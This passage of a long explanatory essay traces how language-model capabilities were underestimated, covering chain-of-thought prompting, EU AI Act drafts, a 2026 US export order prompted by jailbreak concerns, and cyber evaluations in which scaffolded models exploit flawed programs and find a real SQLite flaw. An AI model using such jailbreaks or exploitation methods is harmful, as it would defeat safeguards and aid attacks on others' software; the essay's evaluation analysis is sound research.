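These discoveries did little to change the general view of what language models could do. In October 2021 OpenAI released GSM8K, a benchmark of about 8,500 grade-school word problems, most of which take two to eight steps to solve. In the announcement, which Gwern's directory quotes, OpenAI described AI as "still quite weak at commonsense multistep reasoning". A small sample of children aged 9 to 12 scored 60% on problems from the benchmark. GPT-3 scored 33% after OpenAI fine-tuned it on such problems, and 55% when a second model picked the best of its many attempted solutions.

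Three months later, Wei, Wang and colleagues at Google (2022) named the players' trick chain-of-thought prompting and tested it properly. In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, they wrote eight word problems with worked solutions by hand and put them in the prompt before each new question. For comparison, they also used prompts whose examples gave only the final answers.

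In one illustration, the model has to work out how many apples a cafeteria has if it had 23, used 20 to make lunch and then bought 6 more. The prompt first shows a solved problem in which Roger has 5 tennis balls and buys two cans of 3. If that example gives only the answer, 11, the model answers 27. If the example also shows that two cans of 3 make 6 balls and that 5 + 6 = 11, the model writes out its own steps, 23 − 20 = 3 and then 3 + 6 = 9, and gets the correct answer. The tennis ball example contains no information about apples and doesn't use subtraction.

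Adding written steps to the examples also raised scores on whole benchmarks. On GSM8K, the score of PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion weights, rose from 17.9% to 56.9%, slightly better than OpenAI's fine-tuned system, although PaLM's prompt contained only eight solved problems. (Google announced PaLM in April 2022, so these results come from a later revision of the paper.) The gains were greatest on the hardest problems. On single-step problems, written steps made almost no difference or slightly lowered scores.

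Wei and colleagues also checked whether their results depended on the particular prompt they had used. Two other members of the team wrote their own explanations for the same examples, and further tests used examples from GSM8K itself. The scores varied, but every set of worked examples scored far higher than the answer-only prompt.

### "Let's think step by step"

A worked example still helps the model by showing what a good solution looks like. Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022) removed the example in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*. In experiments run mostly in April and May 2022, they gave the model a question followed by the words "Let's think step by step" and let it write. They then fed the question and the written reasoning back to the model with a short request for the final answer. They used the same phrase for every kind of task and ran the model at temperature zero,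 so the results didn't depend on random sampling.

Their main model was text-davinci-002, a descendant of GPT-3 that OpenAI had fine-tuned to follow instructions. Besides GSM8K, they used MultiArith, an older and easier set of word problems that need more than one operation. The table shows how the same model scored with four kinds of prompt.

| Prompt | MultiArith | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Question only | 17.7% | 10.4% |
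| Eight solved examples, answers only | 33.8% | 15.6% |
| Question and "Let's think step by step" | 78.7% | 40.7% |
| Eight solved examples with written steps | 93.0% | 48.7% |

This largely answers the worry that the human was supplying the reasoning, because the phrase contains no information about any particular problem. It also shows that OpenAI's standard method of 2020 could miss much of what a model could do, since examples without steps raised accuracy less than a third as much as the single phrase did. Later in 2022, Yongchao Zhou and colleagues used a language model to search for better wording and found a longer version that reached 82.0% on MultiArith and 43.0% on GSM8K.

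Kojima and colleagues ran most tests twice, with different wording in the request for the final answer, and not every gain appeared with both. On StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that require several facts, written steps raised the score from 12.7% to 54.8% with the first wording but lowered it from 54.3% to 52.3% with the second. Guessing would score far above 12.7%, so the first wording had probably failed to get usable answers without the steps, and the 42-point gain had nothing to do with reasoning. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, written steps lowered the score from 68.8% to 64.6%. The arithmetic gains remained large with the second wording, as MultiArith rose from 22.7% to 79.3% and GSM8K from 12.5% to 40.5%.

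Another limit is that these figures come from text-davinci-002, not the original GPT-3 of 2020. OpenAI's extra training, on data up to June 2021, may have made text-davinci-002 better at writing out steps, so we can't infer from these figures how the original would have scored. But the effect doesn't require instruction training. The same phrase raised the score of PaLM, which had no such training, from 25.5% to 66.1% on MultiArith and from 12.5% to 43.0% on GSM8K.

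OpenAI's description of AI as "quite weak" was not plainly wrong either, since text-davinci-002, at 40.7%, still scored well below the children. But people had misjudged how weak the model was and how much of that weakness came from their prompts.

### Why writing the steps helps

A model like GPT-3 does a fixed amount of computation for each word fragment it produces, however hard the question is. To answer the apple question with "9" straight away, it has to subtract and add in a single pass through its layers. If it writes "23 − 20 = 3" first, the 3 becomes part of the text, and the next pass only has to add 6 to it. In *NN Inner Monologue*, Gwern describes the written text as a working memory for a model that has no other way to carry intermediate results forward.

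He also suggests that GPT-3 didn't write out its steps unprompted because it had learned to imitate text that people write, and people rarely show all their working.

Wei and colleagues tested some rival explanations on PaLM and LaMDA, an earlier Google model. To test whether the model only needed more computation before answering, they had it write a row of dots in place of the steps, which did about as well as answering directly. To test whether the steps just made relevant knowledge easier for the model to use, they asked for the steps after the answer, and again found no real benefit. Writing only the equation helped on problems of one or two steps but not much on GSM8K, where turning the story into an equation is difficult.

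The result with the dots does not hold for all models. In *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (2024), Pfau and colleagues found that filler dots could replace written steps. So the content of the steps mattered for PaLM, but extra computation can be enough for a model that has learned to use it.

Small improvements in accuracy at each step can greatly improve the chance of a correct answer. Suppose a problem has n steps, the model gets each one right with probability p, and any mistake spoils the answer. If the mistakes are independent, the probability of a correct answer is pⁿ. With five steps, raising p from 90% to 99% raises that probability from about 59% to about 95%. In *NN Inner Monologue*, Gwern argues that written steps raise p by turning one hard task into several easier ones, and that getting the same improvement from a larger model without written steps might take more than ten times the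 scale.

The errors Google's team found fit this picture fairly well. They read 50 of LaMDA's wrong solutions to GSM8K problems and judged 46% of them almost correct, with a slip in calculation, a mixed-up symbol or one missing step. The other 54% showed serious misunderstandings. The formula doesn't describe these well, because a model that has misread the question will probably get several steps wrong together. Of 50 solutions with the right answer, only two had reached it by faulty reasoning.

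### Scores that looked flat

Before 2022, researchers had another reason to think that language models lacked this kind of ability. Larger models did better on most tests, but their scores on multi-step reasoning were often barely higher than those of smaller models. Wei and colleagues and Kojima and colleagues both cite a 2021 study by Jack Rae and colleagues at DeepMind for this pattern, which suggested that making models bigger would not help them reason.

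The formula shows how such a flat line could be misleading. Suppose three models of increasing size get individual steps right 50%, 70% and 90% of the time, and each is given problems with five steps. If they write the steps out, they solve about 3%, 17% and 59% of the problems. If they have to answer at once, and five steps are too many for a single pass, all three score close to zero. The larger models are better at every step, but a test that requires immediate answers can't detect the improvement. Gwern calls this "hidden scaling".

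Wei and colleagues found that prompting a model to write out its reasoning steps helped only in models with around 100 billion weights or more. Smaller models produced fluent but illogical reasoning and often did worse than when they answered directly. A researcher who tried the method on a small model to save money would therefore have had good reason to conclude, wrongly, that it wouldn't help GPT-3 either.

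### What the delay implies about testing before release

Andy Matuschak points out in his notes on *Chain-of-thought reasoning* that Google's paper appeared 19 months after OpenAI's, so it took that long to discover that a public model was much more capable than people had thought. He concludes that it may not be possible to evaluate a model's capabilities reliably before its release, citing *Eight Things to Know about Large Language Models* (2023) by the AI researcher Samuel Bowman, one of several people to have drawn the same inference.

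The 19-month figure is too long, since players had found the trick by July 2020. In one way, the earlier date strengthens Bowman's inference. OpenAI had built GPT-3 and tested it widely, yet its paper did not report the trick. Hobbyists found it soon after they got access, while trying to get a cartoon wolf to do sums. They far outnumbered OpenAI's researchers and used the model in ways no benchmark covered.

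But the short delay also suggests that OpenAI could have found step-by-step prompting itself. The idea was familiar from schools, where teachers tell pupils to show their working. If OpenAI had asked a few dozen outsiders to spend a month getting GPT-3 to do arithmetic by any means they liked, one of them might well have tried it. The episode is better evidence that OpenAI's tests in 2020 were too narrow than that no test would have been good enough.

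Bowman's inference still holds in a more limited form, because people keep inventing new methods after a model is released. Testers can include the methods already known, and they now have no excuse for leaving out step-by-step prompts, but they can't know how much the next method will improve scores. In this case, adding five words to the prompt raised text-davinci-002's score about fourfold on both benchmarks.

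### Models that reason without being told to

Developers soon began training models to reason step by step. By 2023, according to *NN Inner Monologue*, they routinely trained models on worked reasoning written by other models, and companies later trained models to reason at length before answering. These models write out their steps without being asked, so adding "Let's think step by step" to the prompt should make much less difference than it did in 2022.

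Written steps still matter a great deal. A 2026 study by Woodruff and colleagues, listed in Gwern's directory, estimated that without any written reasoning, leading models succeed about half the time on problems that take a person three minutes. A tester who switches off a model's reasoning, or sets a low limit on its length, can therefore still underestimate what it can do, much as testers did in 2020.

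The limit on computation per word may be temporary. Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026) quotes a report that OpenAI's Astra model would use "recurrent depth", a technique that lets it work outside the usual sequence of reasoning steps. A model that can repeat its internal computation before choosing a word could do several steps of a problem without writing them down.

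## 2021–2026: Lawmakers and regulators facing models already in use

When the European Commission proposed the AI Act on 21 April 2021, selected developers had been using GPT-3 for ten months, and players of AI Dungeon had been getting it to do arithmetic for nine. The proposal had no separate rules for models of this kind. This may be another case of experts underestimating an existing system, but the evidence for this is thin. Marcus and Hofstadter made claims about what GPT-3 could not do, which other people could check. The drafts of the AI Act are mostly about who should be responsible for a model and rarely describe what it can or can't do, so any underestimate has to be inferred from what lawmakers covered, what they left out and when they changed their minds.

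### A law about uses

The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation laying down harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2021) sorted the "risks of specific uses of AI" into four levels, from unacceptable to minimal. Most requirements applied to high-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants. A system's level depended largely on its intended purpose, meaning the use the provider described in its instructions and sales material.

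GPT-3 fell under the proposal's definition of AI, which included software that generates content. But OpenAI sold it as a general service for completing text. A firm that built a recruitment tool on GPT-3 would have had to meet the high-risk requirements, while OpenAI probably would not have.

A rule of this kind assumes that the provider's stated purpose is a good guide to how people will use a system. AI Dungeon is a harmless counterexample, since it was meant for entertainment but players used it to multiply numbers.

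The Commission knew that AI in general had many uses. The summary of the European Commission's *Impact assessment on a Regulatory Framework for Artificial Intelligence* called it an "emerging general-purpose technology", and the European Parliament's summary of the proposal mentions a "single future-proof definition of AI". But the proposal didn't provide for a single product with many uses. Its structure came from product-safety law, which is based on what a product is for, so regulating by purpose was a deliberate choice. It is hard to tell whether the drafters considered GPT-3 and thought the rules adequate, or didn't consider it at all.

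### The Council's drafts

The governments of the member states, which negotiate EU laws in the Council of the EU, noticed the gap within months. The Council's progress report of 22 November 2021, *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council*, explained that other companies might build a general-purpose system into their own products, and that its original provider would then have little or no influence over whether those products complied with the law.

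A week later, Slovenia's presidency of the Council of the EU proposed to exempt such systems. Its draft of 29 November 2021 stated that they "shall not be considered as having an intended purpose", so selling or using one would not trigger any of the Act's requirements. A company that gave the system a high-risk purpose would take on the duties itself.

The drafters can't have overlooked generative models, because the same draft added them to the definition of AI and gave text, video and images as examples of their output. The accompanying recital, which the digital-policy group Open Future quotes in *Slovenian presidency proposal to exclude GPAI from scope* (2021), also lists question answering and translation. So negotiators knowingly exempted these models a year before ChatGPT. They may still have underrated what the models could do. The recital doesn't mention programming, for example,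 but its list ends in "etc.", so the omission is weak evidence.

France took over the presidency in January 2022 and reversed the exemption. Its draft of 13 May, the Council of the EU's *Proposition de Règlement du Parlement européen et du Conseil* (2022), covered any general-purpose system that "may be used" as a high-risk system or as part of one. Providers would have had to meet requirements on risk management, data, documentation, accuracy and robustness, even if they sold only a pre-trained model for customers to fine-tune. This came much closer to regulating capability, since the requirements depended on what others might use a system to do.

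The French draft also let providers avoid these duties by excluding all high-risk uses in their instructions. Such instructions don't change what a system can do, and the drafters evidently saw this problem, since they required the exclusion to be in good faith and disallowed it if the provider had "sufficient reasons to consider that the system may be misused". The draft exempted small and medium-sized companies, however capable their systems were.

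The Czech presidency then kept the principle but put off the details. The Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2022) left a later legal act to specify how the high-risk requirements applied to general-purpose systems, after a consultation and a detailed impact assessment. The stated reasons were technical feasibility, changes in the market and a wish to give member states the final say. Member states' ambassadors unanimously agreed on the text on 18 November 2022. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November, and the Council adopted its position on 6 December, as Pingen (2023) reports in *Council's Common Position on Artificial Intelligence Act*.

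Ministers could hardly have rewritten the law in six days. The decision to wait suggests that they saw no urgent danger in the models already on sale, but nobody can test that view the way Sabeti tested GPT-3 on nonsense questions.

### After ChatGPT

ChatGPT raised public awareness of language models more than it improved their abilities. OpenAI fine-tuned it from a model that had finished training in early 2022, while the Council was still negotiating. Developers could pay to use closely related models before ChatGPT was released.

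Mondaq's *EU AI Act Foundation Models and Almost at the Finish Line* places ChatGPT's rise between the Council's draft of the AI Act and the Parliament's. The Parliament's draft added duties for providers of "foundation models", which it defined as models "trained on broad data at scale", designed for general output and adaptable to many tasks. Inside Privacy's *EU Parliament's AI Act Proposals Introduce New Obligations for Foundation Models* called these duties perhaps the most significant change from the earlier drafts. In the text that the Parliament adopted in June 2023, the recitals on high-risk systems also required providers to take account of both the intended purpose and "reasonably foreseeable misuse".

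If a modest change in the technology led to such a large change in the law, lawmakers had probably missed something in 2022. This is the best evidence of misjudgment in the Act's history, but it is indirect. Lawmakers may have underestimated what the models could do, or only how many people would soon use them. Underestimating the number of users would be a mistaken market forecast. It would also be a reasonable ground for changing the law, since a popular model can do more harm than an equally capable one that few people use.

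The next compromise addressed both the ability and the popularity of models. On 28 November 2023, Spain's presidency merged the Council's approach, which covered systems that might have high-risk uses, with the Parliament's, which covered the underlying models. The Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023) created a category of models with "systemic risk" and proposed two numerical tests for it, one based on the amount of computation used in training and the other on whether at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU had access to the model.

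This draft also acknowledged that a developer may not know what its model can do, describing models with systemic risk as ones whose outputs nobody may fully know or understand when the developer builds and releases them. Bowman had drawn much the same conclusion from the history of step-by-step prompting. But the draft defined "high-impact capabilities" as those that match or exceed those "recorded" in the most advanced models, and which capabilities are recorded depends on how well somebody tested the model.

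### Thresholds based on training compute

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations that computers perform to train a model. For a language model like GPT-3, a common approximation is

C ≈ 6 × N × D,

where N is the number of weights and D the number of word fragments processed in training. GPT-3 had 175 billion weights and trained on about 300 billion fragments, which gives roughly 3 × 10²³ operations.

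The Spanish draft presumed that a model had high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁶ operations. The final law, which the European Union (2024) published that July, set the threshold at 10²⁵. Outside estimates put GPT-4, which was already on sale, at about 2 × 10²⁵, above the final threshold but below the draft's. The law requires providers of models with systemic risk to notify the Commission, assess and reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft.

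President Biden's executive order of 30 October 2023 had also set a threshold of 10²⁶ operations, requiring companies to report models trained with more computation and share the results of their safety tests. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, the threshold was only 10²³, an acknowledgement that the same amount of computation can produce very different dangers. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025.

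A model's training compute doesn't change when people find better ways to use the model. Google's PaLM had 540 billion weights and was trained on 780 billion tokens, which took about 2.5 × 10²⁴ operations, a quarter of the EU's threshold of 10²⁵. Wei and colleagues more than tripled its score on GSM8K by changing the prompt. If better elicitation improves performance as much as a fivefold increase in training compute, the low end of the UK AI Security Institute's range, PaLM would perform like a model trained with about 1.3 × 10²⁵ operations, above the threshold.

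The EU's total includes the computation used for fine-tuning before release, but leaves out prompts, tools and repeated attempts because these involve no training. The Commission can adjust the threshold as algorithms and hardware improve, which helps with new models that need less computation to reach the same ability. But a single threshold can't reflect how much two users' results with the same model may differ.

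Defenders of the threshold can reply that it only has to identify which models deserve a closer look. A company has to plan and pay for its computers in advance, so it can work out the total training compute before release and usually before training ends. That total also doesn't depend on whether testers found the right prompt. OpenAI's tests in 2020 gave a misleading picture of GPT-3's arithmetic, but leaving "Let's think step by step" out of a prompt would not have changed the figure for its training compute.

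This is a good defence as long as regulators don't treat a model below the threshold as safe. EU law lets the Commission designate a model below 10²⁵ if its capabilities or reach are equivalent to those of models above it. But to designate a model for its capabilities, the Commission must first learn of them, which requires good elicitation.

### The US export-control order of 2026

By 2026, US officials were restricting existing models because they considered them dangerous. On 9 June Anthropic publicly launched Fable 5. Three days later the government banned all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and a second model, Mythos 5, according to Arab News' *Anthropic cuts access to powerful AI models over government 'national security' order* (2026). The Associated Press called the order the government's most significant step so far to restrict access to advanced AI (*Anthropic says it has taken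 its latest AI models offline*, 2026).

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick gave the order in an "is-informed" letter, which tells a particular company that it needs an export licence without setting a rule for everyone else. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls the use of export controls on AI models, and on access to them, unprecedented. The letter said that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). Anthropic said the government was worried about reported ways to "jailbreak" the models, or get past their safeguards against misuse, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*.

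Jailbreaks are a form of elicitation. A model's refusal to help with a cyberattack is evidence about its safeguards but not its ability, so METR advises testers to treat refusals as spurious failures. A jailbreak can get the model to answer without changing its weights. Officials were therefore right to consider what someone could get from Fable 5 with a jailbreak, as well as what it did when asked directly. But their order doesn't show that they had previously underestimated it. Showing that would require an earlier official statement that the model couldn't do something, followed by a demonstration that it could.

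There is a reasonable case that the order was an overreaction. It applied to foreign nationals everywhere, including those employed by Anthropic. Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman reported for Reuters that the company disabled both models for everyone because it couldn't check users' nationality in real time. Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary in charge of export controls, later told a House committee that the order had not gone through an interagency review and had not needed one (S&P Global, 2026). Bloomberg Law's *Lutnick's Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) described legal doubts about using export law to control the mere use of a model, and concern among developers and their customers about further intervention.

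Lutnick lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access the next day. The Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's advanced Mythos and Fable models* says that Anthropic had added safeguards in the meantime. If these persuaded him, he could have been right to lift the controls without having exaggerated the danger on 12 June. Fox Business, in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, reported that it was unclear which changes or assurances had led to the decision.

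A stronger objection is that a narrower order would have been enough. Before lifting the controls, the Commerce Department authorised release to specific trusted partners, and it could have done so from the start. According to DW, the government asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners. That request also makes it less likely that the order resulted only from a quarrel with Anthropic, which the Defense Department had labelled a "supply-chain risk" in March.

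Whether officials overestimated the models themselves is a separate question, which depends on how much a jailbroken Fable 5 would have helped a military hacker who already had other models and ordinary hacking tools. The concern reported from Lutnick's letter was about who might use the models, so it is little evidence of how much the models would have helped those users.

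## 2023–2026: What tools and agent software added to released models

How much a language model can help a hacker depends on the software around it as well as on whether it will answer. In April 2024, Meta published a test of whether language models could attack flawed programs and reported that none did very well. Two months later, two Google researchers gave one of those models the tools a human security researcher would use. Its score on one group of tests rose from almost zero to the maximum.

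### Meta's test

Bhatt, Chennabasappa and colleagues (2024) described the test in *CYBERSECEVAL 2*. Each task was a program of about 100 lines with a security flaw, and the model had to write an input that exploited it. Software generated most of the programs at random, so a model could not have memorised their answers. The researchers also had a working solution for each generated program, so they knew the task was possible.

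Most models scored zero on the buffer-overflow tests, where a program writes past the end of the memory set aside for some data. Most also scored zero on attacks against a database, although GPT-4 scored 20%. Bhatt and colleagues concluded that language models had "a ways to go" before they did well on such tests, and that existing models would probably not disrupt cyber attack or defence.

The prompt gave the models the program's source code and asked for a reply in JSON, a rigid data format, with one field for the answer. The models could not write out their reasoning, run the program or correct a near miss. Wei and colleagues had already shown that asking for an immediate answer can hide much of what a model can do.

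### Project Naptime

In June 2024, Glazunov and Brand (2024) reported the results of removing these restrictions. They worked at Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in widely used software, and had been building a scaffold called Naptime since mid-2023. It gave a model a code browser, a place to run Python calculations, and a debugger that showed how the program behaved on a given input. The model could take up to 16 steps, reasoning in words between them, and a checker automatically tested its final answer.

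They first reran Meta's prompt to make sure they were starting from the same result. The table shows GPT-4 Turbo's scores on the buffer-overflow tests, where 1.00 is the maximum. When the model had 20 attempts, only the best one counts.

| Set-up | One attempt | 20 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Meta's prompt | 0.02 | 0.20 |
| Naptime | 0.71 | 1.00 |

Meta had reported 0.05, so the rerun roughly reproduced its result. The tools alone added 0.69 and the extra attempts alone added 0.18.

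Even the 0.18 overstates how well Meta's prompt worked, because the tests gave half marks for partial success and Glazunov and Brand saw only partial successes with that prompt. A score of 0.20 made up of half marks means that GPT-4 Turbo half-solved about 40% of the tests and fully solved none. The GPT models' answers varied a lot, which made it more likely that one would earn half marks. Glazunov and Brand expected the score with Meta's prompt to level off near 0.50 however many attempts they allowed, whereas with Naptime, GPT-4 Turbo solved every test.

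The researchers introduced Naptime's reasoning, tools and feedback at the same time, so the comparison doesn't show which mattered most. Letting GPT-4 Turbo reason before answering might have produced much of the gain without a debugger.

Other models benefited by very different amounts. With 20 attempts, Gemini 1.5 Pro rose from 0.02 to 0.99, but GPT-3.5 Turbo only from 0.19 to 0.21. Smaller models had trouble combining several tools in one attempt. Glazunov and Brand's prompt, like Meta's, also didn't mention that the model needed to exploit a memory flaw. When they added one sentence explaining the goal, the 20-attempt score of Gemini 1.5 Flash, a smaller model, rose from 0.26 to 0.72, so their own study had at first underestimated the model.

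In another group of tests, where the model had to make a program crash, the scoring software made some scores too low and others too high. GPT-4 Turbo scored 0.16 with Meta's prompt, but 0.32 with the same prompt after the researchers added a tool that detects memory errors more reliably. The original set-up had apparently missed many successful answers. The researchers then found that some of the programs had an unintended, much easier solution. After they removed it, the best GPT-4 Turbo result, with Naptime and 20 attempts, fell from 0.76 to 0.55. On these corrected tests, Gemini 1.5 Pro did slightly worse with Naptime than without it when it had one attempt (0.22 against 0.27), but much better when it had 20 (0.58 against 0.32).

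Meta's paper was therefore wrong that GPT-4 Turbo had "a ways to go" on the buffer-overflow tests, since the model could already get full marks. But Naptime's results don't contradict the paper's other claim, that the model was not about to disrupt cyber attack or defence. Glazunov and Brand themselves thought that such tools needed substantial progress before they would matter to a security researcher's daily work. Every test contains a flaw and has a known route for the model's input to reach the program, whereas much of the work in real software is finding out where to look.

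### From test programs to real software

Meta responded in July. In *CYBERSECEVAL 3*, Wan, Nikolaidis and colleagues (2024) acknowledged that Naptime had improved on their results and said they planned to explore tools and scaffolds. Yet the same section of the paper said that finding real flaws takes multi-step reasoning with feedback from analysis tools, which it called "beyond the current capabilities of LLMs". GPT-4 Turbo had just done this kind of reasoning in Naptime, although only on small programs.

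They also let Meta's Llama 3 models try to break into a Windows computer by themselves. In 85 runs, the models found open network services but failed every time they tried to exploit one. Wan and colleagues rated the risk of autonomous attacks as low because of the models' "very limited assessed capabilities". They admitted that they had not tried step-by-step prompting, and that a skilled attacker who put more work into prompts, fine-tuning or a scaffold might do better. Because all 85 runs used one set-up, they provide little more evidence than a handful of runs would about what the models could do with those methods.

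The claim about real software held for about three months, until October 2024, when Naptime's successor, Big Sleep, found an unknown and exploitable memory flaw in SQLite, a widely used database program. Google Project Zero (2024) believed this was the first public example of an AI agent finding such a flaw in widely used real software. SQLite's developers fixed the flaw the day they learned of it, before it reached an official release. Big Sleep used Gemini 1.5 Pro, which had scored 0.01 on the buffer-overflow tests with Meta's prompt and one attempt. Google may have updated the model in the meantime, so the two results may come from different versions.

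The team had made the task easier by giving the model recent changes to SQLite's code and asking it to look for related problems that the changes might have left unfixed. Willison, in *From Naptime to Big Sleep*, considers this a good match for language models because they are strong at recognising patterns. But the flaw the model found was only loosely related to the change it had started from. When its first test failed because a component was missing, the model found a substitute and carried on.

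Wan and colleagues had also written that there was no evidence of AI outperforming traditional tools on real programs, and this claim held up better. The traditional method, fuzzing, feeds a program huge numbers of altered inputs until one makes it crash. The Big Sleep team ran a standard fuzzer for 150 hours of processor time without finding the flaw, but they thought a fuzzer designed for the target would probably be at least as effective as their agent. SQLite's regular fuzzing, like GPT-4 Turbo, had failed partly because of how people had set it up. One test program left out the affected component, and another contained an older version of it.

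### Software repair and puzzles

Tests of ordinary programming followed a similar course. In October 2023, Jimenez and colleagues released SWE-bench, a benchmark of 2,294 real problems that users reported in 12 open-source Python projects. A model solves a problem if its code changes pass the project's own tests. The best model at the time, Claude 2, solved 1.96% when a search program chose which files to show it.

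A few months later, Yang and colleagues built SWE-agent, a scaffold with simple commands for searching, viewing and editing files and for running the code. GPT-4 Turbo solved 12.47% of the problems with SWE-agent, up from 1.31% with the search program. On a subset of 300 problems, it solved 11% with an ordinary command line and 18% with SWE-agent. Much of the gain therefore came from access to a computer, but commands designed for a language model also helped, because a model can lose track when a command prints thousands of lines.

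Flaws in the benchmark caused some of the remaining failures. In August 2024 OpenAI published a review in which 93 software developers examined 1,699 SWE-bench problems. They flagged 38.3% as too vaguely described and 61.1% as having tests that might reject a correct solution. OpenAI kept 500 sound problems and called the set SWE-benchVerified. GPT-4o's score rose from 16% on the original benchmark to 33.2% on the new set. Scores also rose among problems of similar difficulty, which suggests that the gain came at least partly from removing unfair problems, not just hard ones.

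The best-known puzzle case is ARC-AGI, a benchmark by the AI researcher François Chollet. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. In June 2024 Chollet helped launch a million-dollar prize for solving the benchmark. He argued that language models did badly on it because they apply patterns stored in training and can't adapt to something new.

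Within a week, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, reported scoring 50% on a public set of puzzles with GPT-4o. He had the model write about 8,000 short Python programs for each puzzle, ran them on the example pairs, and chose among those that reproduced the examples. He also wrote worked examples for the prompt, described the grids in text because the model read images of them poorly, and had it revise some programs after showing it their output. The organisers later found that his method scored 43% on puzzles that were not public, compared with 5% when GPT-4o had to answer directly.

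Chollet replied that this was a form of program search guided by a language model, an approach he had long recommended. That description is fair, and the result doesn't contradict his claim that GPT-4o can't solve most of these puzzles by itself. But the search depended on GPT-4o. A set of 8,000 random programs would not contain the right one, so the model must have come close to the rule often enough that checking its programs against the examples could identify a correct one. The 5% score therefore greatly understated what people could do with GPT-4o in June 2024.

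### Converting improvements into training compute

It is hard to compare a rise from 5% to 43% on puzzles with a rise from 1.31% to 12.47% on software repair. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, proposed a common unit. They reviewed post-training enhancements of five kinds:

- Tools, such as a web browser or calculator that the model learns to use.
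- Prompting, including solved examples and step-by-step reasoning.
- Scaffolding, which organises the model's work and passes information between copies of it.
- Solution choice, meaning ways to generate many answers and pick one.
- Data, meaning better material for fine-tuning.

Naptime combined the first four, since it used tools, room for reasoning, a scaffold and automatic checking of several attempts.

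The unit is the compute-equivalent gain. Suppose a model trained with an amount of compute C reaches a certain score with an enhancement. Let C′ be the compute needed to train a model that reaches the same score without it. Then

compute-equivalent gain = C′ / C.

In OpenAI's work on GSM8K, a benchmark of school word problems, for example, a small version of GPT-3 with about 6.7 billion weights generated 100 solutions to each problem, and a second copy, fine-tuned to recognise correct solutions, picked the best. This system beat the 175-billion-weight GPT-3, which had been fine-tuned on the same problems but gave only one solution. Both models had trained on 300 billion word fragments. If training takes about six operations per weight per word fragment, the small model took about 1.2 × 10²² operations and the large one about 3.2 × 10²³, or 26 times as many. Because the small system did better,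 generating and selecting solutions improved results by more than a 26-fold increase in training computation did.

The system also took little computation to develop. The fine-tuning used 7,500 problems with 100 solutions each, at about 200 fragments per solution, for a total of 150 million fragments, or 0.05% of the original training. But answering a question took about 200 times as much computation as before, because the system had to write 100 solutions and then read them all.

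Davidson and colleagues found that most of the enhancements they studied improved performance more than a fivefold increase in training compute would, and some more than a twentyfold increase would. The gains were often limited to certain tasks. Toolformer, a small model with access to several tools, beat GPT-3 on questions of fact and arithmetic but benefited little from its translation tool.

The researchers themselves caution that individual figures deserve little trust. They ran no experiments and relied on results that other teams had published, often to promote a new method and on benchmarks where it did well. Most of those teams had tested only a few sizes of model. When the researchers estimated the effect of step-by-step prompting from a newer set of models, they found smaller gains than PaLM's results had suggested. For one mathematics model, which chose its most common answer from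 many attempts, their formula gave a training-compute multiplier of 1,200,000, probably because extra training compute helped so little on that benchmark. The survey supports the conclusion that additions that need little compute can improve a model as much as multiplying its training compute several times over, but it doesn't support a precise multiplier for any new model.

### When people are part of the test

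Many tests of usefulness measure a person and a model working together, so the result depends on how they divide the work. In the 2024 diagnosis trial that Lin describes, access to GPT-4 hardly helped the 50 doctors, although the model did well on its own. The researchers had written a careful prompt for the model, while the doctors had no training in using it and could ignore what it wrote.

The later trial gave 70 clinicians a fixed procedure for working with a customised GPT system, and this recovered most of the missing benefit. They scored 85% when they saw the system's opinion before giving their own and 82% when they saw it afterwards. The system alone scored 90%.

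The 2024 trial was a valid test of what happens when a hospital gives doctors a chatbot and no instructions, as many hospitals would. Its results don't justify concluding that GPT-4 was poor at diagnosis or could never help a doctor much. The later trial also doesn't show that either system would do as well with real patients, who don't arrive with a written summary of the relevant facts.

Meta's study of hackers resembles the 2024 trial. Wan and colleagues gave 62 employees, half of them security experts, an hour on a hacking exercise without a language model and then an hour on a similar one with Llama 3 405B as a chatbot. With the model, the novices completed 22% more stages and were about nine minutes faster per stage, while the experts completed 6% fewer stages. Neither difference in stages was statistically significant, and Meta reported that the model did not significantly improve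 participants' performance.

That wording is accurate, but the volunteers' results varied so much that the study could have detected only a large effect. Everyone used the model in the second hour, so practice may explain some of the novices' improvement. But some volunteers lost time waiting for the model to finish long replies so that observers would have a complete record. The study is decent evidence that a Llama 3 chatbot did not turn beginners into capable hackers within an hour, but little evidence about what they could have done after a month of practice or with a scaffold like Naptime.

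### How many tokens a model may use

By 2025 most serious tests gave models tools, and debate shifted to how long a model could work. Evaluators usually limit this in tokens, the word fragments that a model reads and writes. Until recently, raising the limit made little difference because models got stuck early. But the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the security company Irregular found in AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* (2026) that models released since November 2025 could make good use of limits 10 to 50 times higher than usual.

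Models solved about 8% of AISI's hacking tasks only after it raised the token limit from 10 million to 50 million. Success rates rose by roughly the same amount each time the budget doubled, so each further gain of that size costs twice as much as the last. Even so, a run with the higher limit cost only about $10 on average and never more than $60. At $10 a run, five attempts at each of 71 tasks would cost about $3,600 per model, which a government institute and many criminals could afford.

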